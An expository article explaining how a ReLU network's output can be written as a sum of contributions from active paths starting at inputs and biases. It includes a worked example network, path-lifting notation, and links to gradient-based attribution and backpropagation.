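# Writing a neural network's output as a sum of path contributions from inputs and biases

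## Neurons, gates and paths

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into one or more output numbers. It does this in stages, using many small units called neurons. In many of these networks, each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given input, the output of such a network equals a sum with one term for each route through neurons that are on, meaning that their output is positive. Each route starts at either an input or a bias, which is a constant that a neuron adds to its total before applying ReLU. Theorists first used this sum to study how networks train and how complex they are. Later work uses it to explain why a network gave a particular input its score.

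### Neurons, weights and biases

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called its bias. It applies an activation function to this sum, $z$, and outputs the result. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, each hidden layer works on the numbers from the layer before it, and the output layer produces the network's result. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input.

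Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, describe such a network as a graph with weighted, one-way connections between nodes and no loops. A bias can be represented as the weight on a connection from an extra node whose value is always 1. A path can then begin at either an input or a bias, but only the input changes from one image to the next.

An image classifier with ten classes has ten output neurons, and each produces a class score, or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually address the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, follows this convention. The logit also suits the path view because softmax takes exponentials and divides, so a probability does not split into path terms the way a logit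 does.

Image networks contain a few other parts. A convolution is a linear layer that applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, so many connections share the same weight. Max pooling passes on the largest of a small group of values and drops the rest. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to a later one, bypassing the layers in between. Batch normalization shifts and rescales a neuron's value using statistics from the training data. After training, this amounts to multiplying the value by one constant and adding another.

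*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) fits convolutions, batch normalization, skip connections and max pooling into one framework of paths. Convolutions and batch normalization become ordinary weights and biases, and skip connections create shorter paths. Max pooling keeps only the paths that arrive through the neuron with the largest value. The framework doesn't cover attention, the core mechanism of today's language models.

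### ReLU as a gate

ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, and its formula is $\max(0, z)$. The same function is also a product:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z \cdot g, \qquad g = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \quad g = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The factor $g$ is the neuron's gate. Writing ReLU this way leaves the neuron's output unchanged but separates the size of the signal from whether it passes through.

For example, a neuron with a single input $x$, a weight of −1 and a bias of 5 computes $z = 5 - x$. If $x = 2$, then $z = 3$, so the gate is 1 and the neuron outputs 3. If $x = 7$, then $z = -2$, so the gate is 0 and the neuron outputs 0.

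*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) counts the gate as off when $z$ is exactly 0, while Gonon and colleagues count it as on. The neuron outputs 0 either way, so the choice does not affect the network's output.

The list of all gate states for one input is that input's activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, each neuron either always outputs its $z$ or always outputs 0, so the whole network computes a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. The neuron above has two linear regions: inputs below 5, where it outputs $5 - x$, and inputs of 5 or more, where it outputs 0.

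Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in common use, no two of them equivalent. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. It has seven when regions are defined by activation patterns, and they call these activation regions. Other definitions depend only on the function the network computes, not on its gates.

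The counts differ when two different patterns produce the same function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the example of a layer that is entirely off, so that the output is the same whichever gates are open in earlier layers. An account in terms of paths depends on the gates, so it should define regions by their patterns. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that these regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two inputs in the same region never leaves it.

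Sixty hidden neurons allow $2^{60}$ lists of zeros and ones, about a billion billion, but most of these never occur, so the network has far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the input space. They found roughly half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for sixty neurons. Training changed the count very little.

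### Paths

A path is a route along the network's connections that ends at the output. An input path starts at an input, and a bias path starts at a neuron's bias. Bias paths vary in length because every layer after the input has biases. The shortest starts at the output neuron's own bias and crosses no connections. The product of the weights along a path is its path weight.

A path is active for a given input if every gate on it is 1. Its contribution to the output is the starting value (the input or the bias) times the path weight times the gates, so a single gate at 0 makes the contribution 0. The path weight is the same for every input, but whether the path is active can change from one input to the next. This depends on more than the path's own starting value, because each gate depends on its neuron's whole sum, which includes the contributions of all paths that reach the neuron.

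Paths far outnumber weights. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015), a paper on training methods, used networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, such a network has about 19 million weights, but each class score has 784 × 4,000 × 4,000, or about 12.5 billion, input paths. If every neuron has a bias, about 16 million bias paths also lead to each score, nearly all from the first hidden layer.

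Many of these paths are inactive for any one input. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reports that about half of the hidden neurons in a freshly initialized network output exactly zero. If the gates switched independently, about one in eight paths through three hidden layers would be active. Real gates are not independent, so this is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

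### Accounting for a score and predicting a change

Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a scooter may want to know where the score came from, or how the score would change if the picture were different. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) distinguish these questions as decomposition and sensitivity analysis. Decomposition divides the score among the pixels, so that the parts add up to the score. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score.

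Sensitivity and decomposition can highlight quite different parts of an image. In the scooter photograph, Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on stretches of empty street, because painting something like a motorbike there would have raised the scooter score. Their decomposition highlighted the parts of the picture that looked like a scooter.

Decomposition and sensitivity analysis differ even for a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each pixel value $x_p$ times its weight $w_p$. Decomposition assigns pixel $p$ the term $x_p w_p$, whereas sensitivity analysis assigns it $w_p^2$ or $|w_p|$, which does not depend on $x_p$.

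Completeness is the property that the parts add up, and it has two definitions. Samek and colleagues require the parts to add up to the score itself. Sarpong and Commey require them to add up to the difference between the input's score and the score of a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. A sum over paths is complete by the first definition if it includes the bias paths.

Completeness means that the path contributions at a given input sum to the output, but we can learn little from it about how the output changes with the input. Suppose the neuron with $z = 5 - x$ feeds the output through a weight of 1, with no further bias. At $x = 2$, the input path contributes −2 and the bias path 5, which sum to the output of 3. Extending the same sum to $x = 7$ would give −7 + 5 = −2, but the gate is closed there and the output is 0. The input still matters at $x = 7$, even though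 both contributions are 0, because lowering $x$ to 4 opens the gate and raises the output to 1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general for a popular family of methods. Their theorem covers attributions that are complete relative to a baseline and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. The widely used methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

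One example is a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher credit score would change the model's prediction of default. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the attribution cannot in general answer such questions better than by random guessing. Raising a feature with a positive share may not raise the output, and the output may still depend on a feature whose share is zero.

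These methods remain unreliable even for infinitesimally small changes to the input, because they still depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple local methods, such as taking the gradient, more reliable for such changes. A path sum has no baseline, and its active paths carry the same local information as the gradient. Well inside a linear region, a small enough change flips no gates, so the active paths determine how the output responds. A larger change can flip gates, and then the original contributions no longer apply. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution from the causal effect of intervening on a feature, and they consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

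### From loss surfaces to explanations

Glorot and colleagues described the idea in words in 2011. They observed that the only nonlinearity in a ReLU network is "path selection", the choice of which neurons are active, and that the output is linear once that choice is fixed.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) wrote a network's output as an explicit sum over all paths from inputs to output, with each path marked 1 if active and 0 if inactive. They wanted to know why training large networks so often ends in good solutions, and they needed a formula for the loss surface, the network's error as a function of its weights. To borrow results from the physics of disordered magnets, they assumed, among other things, that every path is active at random with the same probability, independently of the input. They conceded that some of their assumptions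 might be unrealistic, but the sum doesn't depend on any of them. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended this approach to networks with skip connections and batch normalization.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proposed measuring a network's complexity with a path norm, which raises the absolute value of every path weight to a chosen power and adds up the results over all paths. They reasoned that a large weight into a neuron hardly matters if no strong path leads out of it. A few months later, *Path-SGD* built a training method on this measure. One advantage is that multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the function the network computes nor the weight of any input path. But a path norm depends only on the weights and counts active and inactive paths alike, so it cannot by itself explain why a particular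 photograph got its score.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated each path into its weights and its gates to find out which of the two encodes what a network has learned. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto and colleagues, 2020) describes a trained network as a collection of linear functions, one for each activation pattern, and explains the network's prediction for an input using the function that applies to it. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) objects that using one function per pattern combines active neurons that support opposite answers. It builds explanations from chosen paths instead, and its sum includes the biases of every layer, which Choromanska and colleagues had left out.

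## How the output becomes a sum over active paths

The path sum follows from the definition of a ReLU network by ordinary algebra. We write each ReLU's output as its weighted sum times its gate, substitute each layer into the next, and multiply out the brackets. Each step is exact, so the path sum equals the network's output for every input.

### Substituting one layer into the next

The smallest useful case, which Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use to introduce the idea, has one input $x$ and one hidden neuron. Call the neuron's incoming weight $v$, its bias $\beta$, its gate $g$ and its outgoing weight $u$, and leave out the output bias for now. The output is

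$$y = u \cdot g \cdot (vx + \beta) = \underbrace{x \cdot vu \cdot g}_{\text{input path}} + \underbrace{\beta \cdot u \cdot g}_{\text{bias path}}.$$

The input path has starting value $x$ and path weight $vu$. The bias path has starting value $\beta$ and path weight $u$. Its weight doesn't include $v$ because the neuron adds its bias after multiplying the input by $v$. Both paths share the gate $g$.

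With several inputs and several hidden neurons, the same step gives one term for every pair of an input and a neuron, plus one term for every neuron's bias. A second hidden layer takes one more round of substitution. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ in the first hidden layer, $w'_{ki}$ the weight from there to neuron $k$ in the second, and $u_k$ the weight from neuron $k$ to the output. A prime marks the biases and gates of the second layer. Then

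$$y = \sum_{j,i,k} x_j\, w_{ij}\, g_i\, w'_{ki}\, g'_k\, u_k \;+\; \sum_{i,k} \beta_i\, g_i\, w'_{ki}\, g'_k\, u_k \;+\; \sum_{k} \beta'_k\, g'_k\, u_k \;+\; \beta_{\text{out}}.$$

Each term follows one path through the network. From left to right, it lists a starting value, then the gates and weights in the order they act on the signal. The triple sum covers paths from the inputs, the double sum covers paths from the first hidden layer's biases, and the single sum covers paths from the second hidden layer's biases. The output bias is a separate term.

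Every further layer repeats the pattern. Each existing term picks up one more weight and one more gate, and the new layer's biases start terms of their own. For a network with $N$ hidden layers, Lim and colleagues write out the full result: one sum for the input paths, one for the biases of each hidden layer, and the output bias. All of it fits in one line:

$$y = \sum_{\text{paths}} (\text{starting value}) \times (\text{path weight}) \times (\text{product of the gates on the path}).$$

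An input path passes $N$ gates. A path from a bias in the last hidden layer passes one, and the output bias passes none.

The gates are still symbols in the algebra, so computing numerical values requires first running the network on the input and recording which neurons are on.

A path crosses each layer at most once, so no weight appears twice in the same term. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) show in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that, while the gates stay fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights and biases, with no weight or bias raised to a power above one. If someone doubles one weight and no gate changes, the contribution of every path through that connection doubles and the other contributions stay the same.

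### A small network to check by hand

Lim and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has two inputs, two neurons $a$ and $b$ in the first hidden layer, and one neuron $c$ in the second:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4),$$
$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 2), \qquad y = c - 1.$$

For the input $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 4)$, all three gates are open. Neuron $a$ outputs 3 and neuron $b$ outputs 1. Neuron $c$ receives 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and passes it on, so the network's output is 3.

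The network has eight paths, four from the inputs and four from the biases. The table lists each path's contribution at (1, 4) and at (1, 2), where neuron $b$ is off.

| Path | Starting value | Path weight | Contribution at (1, 4) | Contribution at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to a \to c \to y$ | $x_1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2 \to a \to c \to y$ | $x_2$ | +1 | +4 | +2 |
| $x_1 \to b \to c \to y$ | $x_1$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
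| $x_2 \to b \to c \to y$ | $x_2$ | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| **All input paths** | | | **−2** | **+1** |
| bias of $a$, then $c \to y$ | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| bias of $b$, then $c \to y$ | −4 | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| bias of $c$, then $y$ | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| output bias | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **All bias paths** | | | **+5** | **+1** |
| **Output** | | | **3** | **2** |

At (1, 4) the inputs contribute −2 to the output and the biases contribute +5. The largest bias contribution comes from neuron $b$, which has a bias of −4. Its connection to $c$ has a weight of −1, so the bias adds 4 to the output. The sign of a bias alone therefore doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the output.

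The input $x_2$ contributes +4 through $a$ and −4 through $b$, which cancel. The total contribution is therefore −2 from $x_1$ and 0 from $x_2$. Wherever all three gates are open, the network computes $y = -2x_1 + 5$, which does not depend on $x_2$. The coefficient −2 is the total weight of the active paths from $x_1$, which is also the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$. A total of 0 can mean that an input has no active paths, or that it has strong paths with opposite signs that cancel. The individual path contributions show which is the case.

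The number of terms in the sum depends on what counts as one path. Lim and colleagues define a path as a set of connected hidden neurons, so one term includes all contributions that enter at the same first-layer neuron and follow the same route. At (1, 4), the route through $a$ and $c$ gives $-x_1 + x_2 = 3$, and the route through $b$ and $c$ gives $-x_1 - x_2 + 4 = -1$. Adding $c$'s bias of 2 and the output bias of −1 to these two terms again gives 3. The finer division used here keeps each input and each bias separate, so the bias contributions can be totaled on their own.

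### What a closed gate removes

If $x_2$ drops from 4 to 2, neuron $b$ receives 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so its gate is 0. Neuron $a$ outputs 1, $c$ outputs 3, and the network outputs 2.

Three paths run through $b$, one from each input and one from $b$'s bias. Each has $b$'s gate as a factor, so all three contributions are 0, even though the gate at $c$ is open. The five remaining paths contribute −1, +2, 0, +2 and −1, which add up to 2.

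An active path can also contribute 0, if its starting value or one of its weights is 0. For example, the path from the bias of $a$ is active at both inputs but contributes 0 because the bias is 0. In their main text, Lim and colleagues state that a path's term is non-zero exactly when the path is active. The proof in their appendix adds the missing condition that the term must be non-zero before the gates multiply it.

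A bias path includes only the gates from its own neuron onward. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) defines the product for a path as running over the gates of all its neurons, including the one where it starts, and counts the output neuron as always open because it has no ReLU. The path from the bias of $c$ therefore has a single gate, the one at $c$. The gates of $a$ and $b$ are not in this product, although both neurons affect whether $c$ is on.

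The example's three gates allow eight activation patterns, of which six occur. The other two would need $b$ and $c$ to be off together, which is impossible because $c$ receives at least 2 whenever $b$ is off.

| Gates of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Example input | Active paths | Output throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 4) | 8 | $-2x_1 + 5$ |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | $-x_1 + x_2 + 1$ |
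| 0, 1, 1 | (4, 1) | 5 | $-x_1 - x_2 + 5$ |
| 0, 0, 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (4, 5) | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (5, 2) | 1 | −1 |

When $a$ and $b$ are both off, no input path remains, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias of $c$ and the output bias. When $c$ is off, only the output bias is left. Bias paths that start late in a network pass through few gates, so they can stay active when every input path is closed. The last two rows also show two activation patterns with the same output function, as Hanin and Rolnick described for a layer that is entirely off.

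In a fully connected network, the number of active paths from one input to one output is the product of the numbers of open neurons in the hidden layers, so a single layer with few open neurons is enough to make most of the paths inactive. Alexandr and Montúfar give an example with two hidden layers of three neurons each. With three neurons open in one layer and two in the other, six of the nine paths are active. In another example, the hidden layers have two, two and three neurons, of which two, one and one are open, and only two of the twelve paths are active.

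They also prove that, for inputs that share one activation pattern, such a network can produce exactly the same outputs as a smaller, purely linear network that contains only the open neurons. For these inputs, deleting every closed neuron leaves the output unchanged.

### A path that contributes nothing can still matter

At (1, 2), neuron $b$'s closed gate lowers the output by 1 compared with an open gate, even though deleting $b$ leaves the output at 2. If $b$'s gate were forced open at this input and the rest of the network ran as usual, $b$ would pass on −1 instead of 0, neuron $c$ would receive 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the output would be 3. The three paths through $b$ would contribute −1, −2 and +4, a total of +1.

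Deleting neuron $b$ compares the network with one that lacks $b$, while forcing its gate open compares the network with one in which $b$ is linear and can pass on negative numbers, which a ReLU neuron never does. Nobody would use the forced version as a network, but comparing against it measures the nonlinearity's effect at this input, which no term in the path sum represents.

By the formula, forcing a closed neuron open adds to the output the neuron's weighted sum times the total weight of the active routes from it to the output, as long as the later gates stay as they are. For $b$ this is −1 × −1 = +1. A closed neuron's weighted sum is never positive, so any change from opening it has the opposite sign to that total weight.

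Neuron $b$ also limits how far the output can rise. If $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ increases from 2, the output is at first $-x_1 + x_2 + 1$, so it rises by 1 for every unit of $x_2$. At $x_2 = 3$ the output reaches 3 and $b$'s weighted sum reaches 0. Beyond that point $b$ is on, and the path from $x_2$ through $b$ cancels the path through $a$, so the output stays at 3 however large $x_2$ becomes. The account at (1, 2) gives $x_2$ a contribution of +2 and every path through $b$ a contribution of 0, so it doesn't show that $b$ is the one neuron keeping the output from rising above 3.

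### Skip connections, pooling and normalization

The formula doesn't depend on layers, though they make the derivation easier to write down. Gonon and colleagues prove it for any ReLU network without loops. They order the neurons so that each comes after all the neurons that feed it, and show that each neuron's output is the sum of the contributions of all the paths that end there.

The claim holds for an input because the only path that ends there is the input itself. Each path that ends at a later neuron either starts at that neuron's own bias or extends exactly one path that ends at a neuron feeding it. If the claim holds for all the neurons that feed it, then multiplying their sums by the connecting weights, adding the bias, and multiplying the result by the gate counts every path to the new neuron exactly once. Repeating this step for each neuron in order proves the claim for the output.

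Gonon and colleagues separate the formula into two objects. The path-lifting, $\Phi(\theta)$, is a list with one number per path, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases. For an input path this number is the path weight, and for a bias path it is the bias times the path weight. The path activations, $A(\theta, x)$, form a table of zeros and ones with one row per path, one column per input and one extra column for the biases. An entry is 1 if the path is active and starts in that column. The output is then

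$$y = \left\langle \Phi(\theta),\; A(\theta, x)\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. The 1 below $x$ is the starting value for the bias paths, since $\Phi$ already contains the biases.

For the example network, with the paths in the order of the first table,

$$\Phi = (-1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -1,\ 0,\ 4,\ 2,\ -1).$$

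At the input (1, 4), we multiply $\Phi$ by the list (1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and get 3. At (1, 2), we multiply it by (1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and get 2. $\Phi$ is the same both times, and only the other list depends on the input.

The path-lifting alone does not determine what a network computes. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two networks, each with one input, one hidden neuron and no biases. The first has both weights equal to 1, so it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The second has both weights equal to −1, so it computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each network has a single path, with a path weight of 1. Yet their outputs are 2 and 0 at $x = 2$, and 0 and −2 at $x = -2$, because for any nonzero input the gate is open in only one of them.

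The general form covers the usual parts of an image network as follows.

- **Skip connections** add shorter paths. If the example network had a direct connection of weight 0.5 from $x_2$ to $y$, a ninth path would contribute $0.5x_2$ at every input, because no gate lies on it.
- **Average pooling** is a neuron without a ReLU. If it averages four values, each incoming weight is ¼ and its gate is always 1.
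- **Max pooling** needs gates on connections instead of neurons. If the values 3, 5 and 2 enter a pooling neuron, the connection that carries the 5 gets a gate of 1 and the other two get 0. In a tie, the connection that comes first in a fixed order wins, so exactly one is open.
- **Batch normalization** turns a weighted sum $z$ into $\gamma(z - \mu)/s + \delta$, where all four constants are fixed once training ends. Each incoming weight $w$ becomes $\gamma w / s$, and the bias $\beta$ becomes $\gamma(\beta - \mu)/s + \delta$.

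Designers often omit the biases from convolutions that are followed by batch normalization. Folding the normalization into the weights generally gives each of these convolutions a bias, so the network's path sum still contains bias paths from every normalized layer.

### Recent uses in theory

As long as no gate changes, the output is a linear function of the path products in $\Phi$, but not of the weights, because weights multiply one another along a path. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) states that for any finite set of inputs and almost any setting of the weights, all the outputs depend linearly on $\Phi$ as long as the weights change only slightly. This linearity has made the path-lifting a common tool in recent theoretical work on ReLU networks.

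Gagneux and colleagues use the path sum to determine when a network computes a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Some image reconstruction methods need such functions. The standard way to guarantee convexity is to forbid negative weights after the first layer, but this also rules out some convex networks. When a neuron switches on, the slope of the output jumps by the neuron's incoming weights times the total weight of the active paths from it to the output. If the function is convex, this total cannot be negative at any point where only that neuron switches.

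They give an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each. One first-layer neuron has two routes to the output, with weights −1 and +2. At the points where this neuron switches, the −1 route is open only when the +2 route is also open, so the weights of the open routes add up to 0, 1 or 2. The function is convex despite the negative weight, and no network of the same size that follows the standard rule can compute it. The function computed by the network of Lim and colleagues is not convex. The only route from $b$ to the output has a weight of −1, so the output bends downward when $b$ switches on and levels off at 3.

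The 2024 paper by Gonon and colleagues bounds how much the output can change when the weights change. If no weight or bias changes sign, though any may become 0, the output changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the path products, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or by 1, whichever is greater. In the example network at (1, 4), deleting the connection from $x_2$ to $b$ changes one path product from −1 to 0, so the bound is 4. Deleting it switches $b$ off and raises the output from 3 to 4, so the bound is loose here, but it holds even though a gate flipped. Gonon and colleagues apply the bound to pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without.

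Other work aims to speed up training. Many settings of the weights share the same path products and compute the same function, and Lebeurrier and colleagues choose the one from which training should progress most directly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, ordinary training needed 1.5 times as many passes through the data as their method to reach the same accuracy. *GLAI* (2025) proves the path formula for fully connected networks and proposes speeding up training by separating the information encoded in the activation patterns from that encoded in the weights.

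Alexandr and Montúfar ask which outputs a network can produce. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, and consider the inputs for which only one particular hidden neuron is on. Every active path then runs through that neuron, so the two outputs keep the same ratio across these inputs. Changing the weights can change the ratio, but it is still constant across inputs that share this activation pattern. For larger networks, they derive similar constraints on the outputs, as equations that hold for any weights.

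Verbockhaven gives an elementary proof that small changes to the weights and biases can move the path products in only as many independent directions as there are weights and biases, minus the number of hidden neurons. The example network has seven weights, four biases and three hidden neurons, which gives eight directions for eight paths. In a network of this shape with no weight or bias equal to 0, small changes can therefore alter any one path product while the other seven stay the same.

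Large networks don't have this freedom. In the MNIST network with 12.5 billion input paths for each class score, the path products can vary in only about 19 million independent directions. Almost any change to one path therefore changes many others, so the contributions in a large path sum can't be adjusted one at a time. There are also too many paths to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number in ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier by current standards, at around $10^{53}$.

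## Adding up paths without listing them

A digit classifier with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 neurons is tiny by current standards. It has about 150,000 weights, but each class score has 784 × 128⁴, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹, paths from inputs and another 270 million from biases. If half the neurons in every hidden layer are on for a given image, one input path in sixteen is active, which leaves 13 billion. A computer that adds a billion terms per second could add the full list in three and a half minutes. For ResNet-18's $10^{53}$ paths, it would need about $10^{44}$ seconds, compared with less than $10^{18}$ seconds since the universe began.

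We can find the totals without listing every path because paths overlap. All paths that reach a given neuron have the same routes available from there to the output, so we can add up those routes once and reuse the result. This applies the distributive law, $pq + pr = p(q + r)$, one layer at a time.

### One backward pass

For each neuron $v$, let $d_v$ be the total weight of the active routes from its weighted sum to the output, with its own gate included. The output neuron has $d = 1$. For every other neuron,

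$$d_v = g_v \sum_u w_{uv}\, d_u,$$

where $u$ runs over the neurons that $v$ feeds and $w_{uv}$ is the weight from $v$ to $u$. Each route out of $v$ takes one connection and then follows a route that $d_u$ already includes, so the formula counts every route exactly once. An input has no gate, so its total is the same sum without $g_v$.

In the example network at (1, 4), $d_c = 1$, $d_a = 1$ and $d_b = -1$. The two connections from $x_1$ give (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −2, and those from $x_2$ give (1)(1) + (1)(−1) = 0. Multiplying each total by its starting value gives contributions of −2 and 0 from the inputs, and 0, +4, +2 and −1 from the biases of $a$, $b$, $c$ and the output. These add up to the network's output, 3.

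After an ordinary run of the network to find the gates, the calculation uses each weight once. For the digit classifier, this takes about 150,000 multiplications per class score.

This procedure is backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) starts from Bauer's 1974 result that the derivative of the output with respect to any earlier quantity is a sum over all paths between the two. Each path's term is the product of the derivatives along it. In a ReLU network, the derivative along a connection is its weight and the derivative across a neuron is its gate, so $d_v$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $v$'s weighted sum.

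### Gradients as path totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of any ReLU network satisfies

$$y = \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} + \sum_v \beta_v \frac{\partial y}{\partial \beta_v}.$$

The first sum is gradient×input, which multiplies each input's value by the output's derivative with respect to that input. The second sum does the same for the biases.

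The path sum gives a short proof. The input $x_j$ appears in it only as the starting value of the paths that begin at $x_j$. A small enough change in $x_j$ flips no gates, so the output's derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the total weight of the active paths from $x_j$. Multiplying this derivative by $x_j$ gives the total contribution of those paths. The same holds for each bias. These totals add up to the whole path sum, which is the output.

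If a neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0, the derivative may not exist. Software then sets the gate to 0 or 1, and the totals add up to the network's output either way.

Srinivas and Fleuret's proof uses scaling. If we multiply the input and every bias of a ReLU network by the same positive number, no gate changes and the output scales by the same factor. Doubling the input and biases in the example at (1, 4) gives $a = 6$, $b = 2$, $c = 8$ and an output of 6. When a function scales this way, its output equals the sum of each input and bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. This proves that the terms add up to the output, while the path argument also shows that each term is the total of one group of paths.

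At (1, 4) the gradient is (−2, 0), so gradient×input gives $x_2$ a total of 0 because its two paths cancel. It also leaves out the 5 that the biases contribute.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a score backward through the network by fixed rules, can produce the same input totals. One common version, ε-LRP, matches gradient×input up to a scaling factor if one ignores the small constant that keeps its divisions stable (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*).

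The second sum has to include the biases that come from batch normalization, or the identity won't hold. Srinivas and Fleuret call these implicit biases and found that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

### Cutting the network at any layer

The identity also holds for the upper part of a network. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, treats the outputs of a layer $l$ as inputs to the layers after it. This gives one exact sum for each choice of $l$:

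$$y = \sum_i h_i^{(l)} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} + \sum_{l' > l} \sum_v \beta_v^{(l')} \frac{\partial y}{\partial \beta_v^{(l')}}.$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and the biases that remain are those of later layers. With $l = 0$, the $h_i$ are the inputs and the formula is Srinivas and Fleuret's identity. The example network at (1, 4) gives these sums:

| Where we cut | Terms at the cut | Later biases | Sum |
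|---|---|---|---|
| At the inputs | $x_1$: −2, $x_2$: 0 | 0, +4, +2, −1 | 3 |
| After $a$ and $b$ | $a$: +3, $b$: −1 | +2, −1 | 3 |
| After $c$ | $c$: +4 | −1 | 3 |

A neuron's term is the sum of all paths through it, wherever they start. The +3 for $a$ combines contributions of −1, +4 and 0, and the −1 for $b$ combines −1, −4 and +4. Moving the cut therefore changes which paths cancel inside a single term. The two paths from $x_2$ cancel when the cut is at the inputs. When the cut is after the first hidden layer, they are in different neurons' terms, and the −4 path through $b$ cancels with the +4 from $b$'s bias.

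Grabska-Barwińska applied these sums to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, which gave a photograph of a gazelle a gazelle score of 23.7. Cutting after the sixth layer, for example, divides this score into the terms of that layer's neurons and the bias terms of layers 7 to 16. Convolutional layers keep the spatial arrangement of the image, so their terms can also be shown as a heat map. Most of the maps concentrated on the gazelle, but the bias terms of the last convolutional layer were strongest around the edges of the picture, which Grabska-Barwińska considers an artifact. The sum was still exact, so exactness doesn't guarantee a sensible map.

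A valid cut must cross every path exactly once. In a network with skip connections, the cut must therefore lie between blocks or, if it lies inside a block, include the values on the skip connections around it. In a zero-bias network, the second sum is zero, so the terms of any layer add up to the whole score.

### One linear function for a whole region

We can also compute the formula that applies throughout an input's linear region, rather than totals for that input alone. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) do this with a method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox records the activation pattern for an input, then multiplies the weight matrices from the first layer onward, leaving out closed neurons. This expresses every neuron's weighted sum, and finally every class score, as a linear function of the input plus a constant.

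By their cost formula, this takes about 40 million multiplications for the digit classifier with ten classes, compared with about 1.5 million for ten backward passes. The extra work yields the formulas of the hidden neurons, and these define the boundaries of the region. In the example, the region around (1, 4) consists of the inputs that satisfy three conditions, one for each open gate:

$$x_2 > x_1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 > 4, \qquad x_1 < 3.$$

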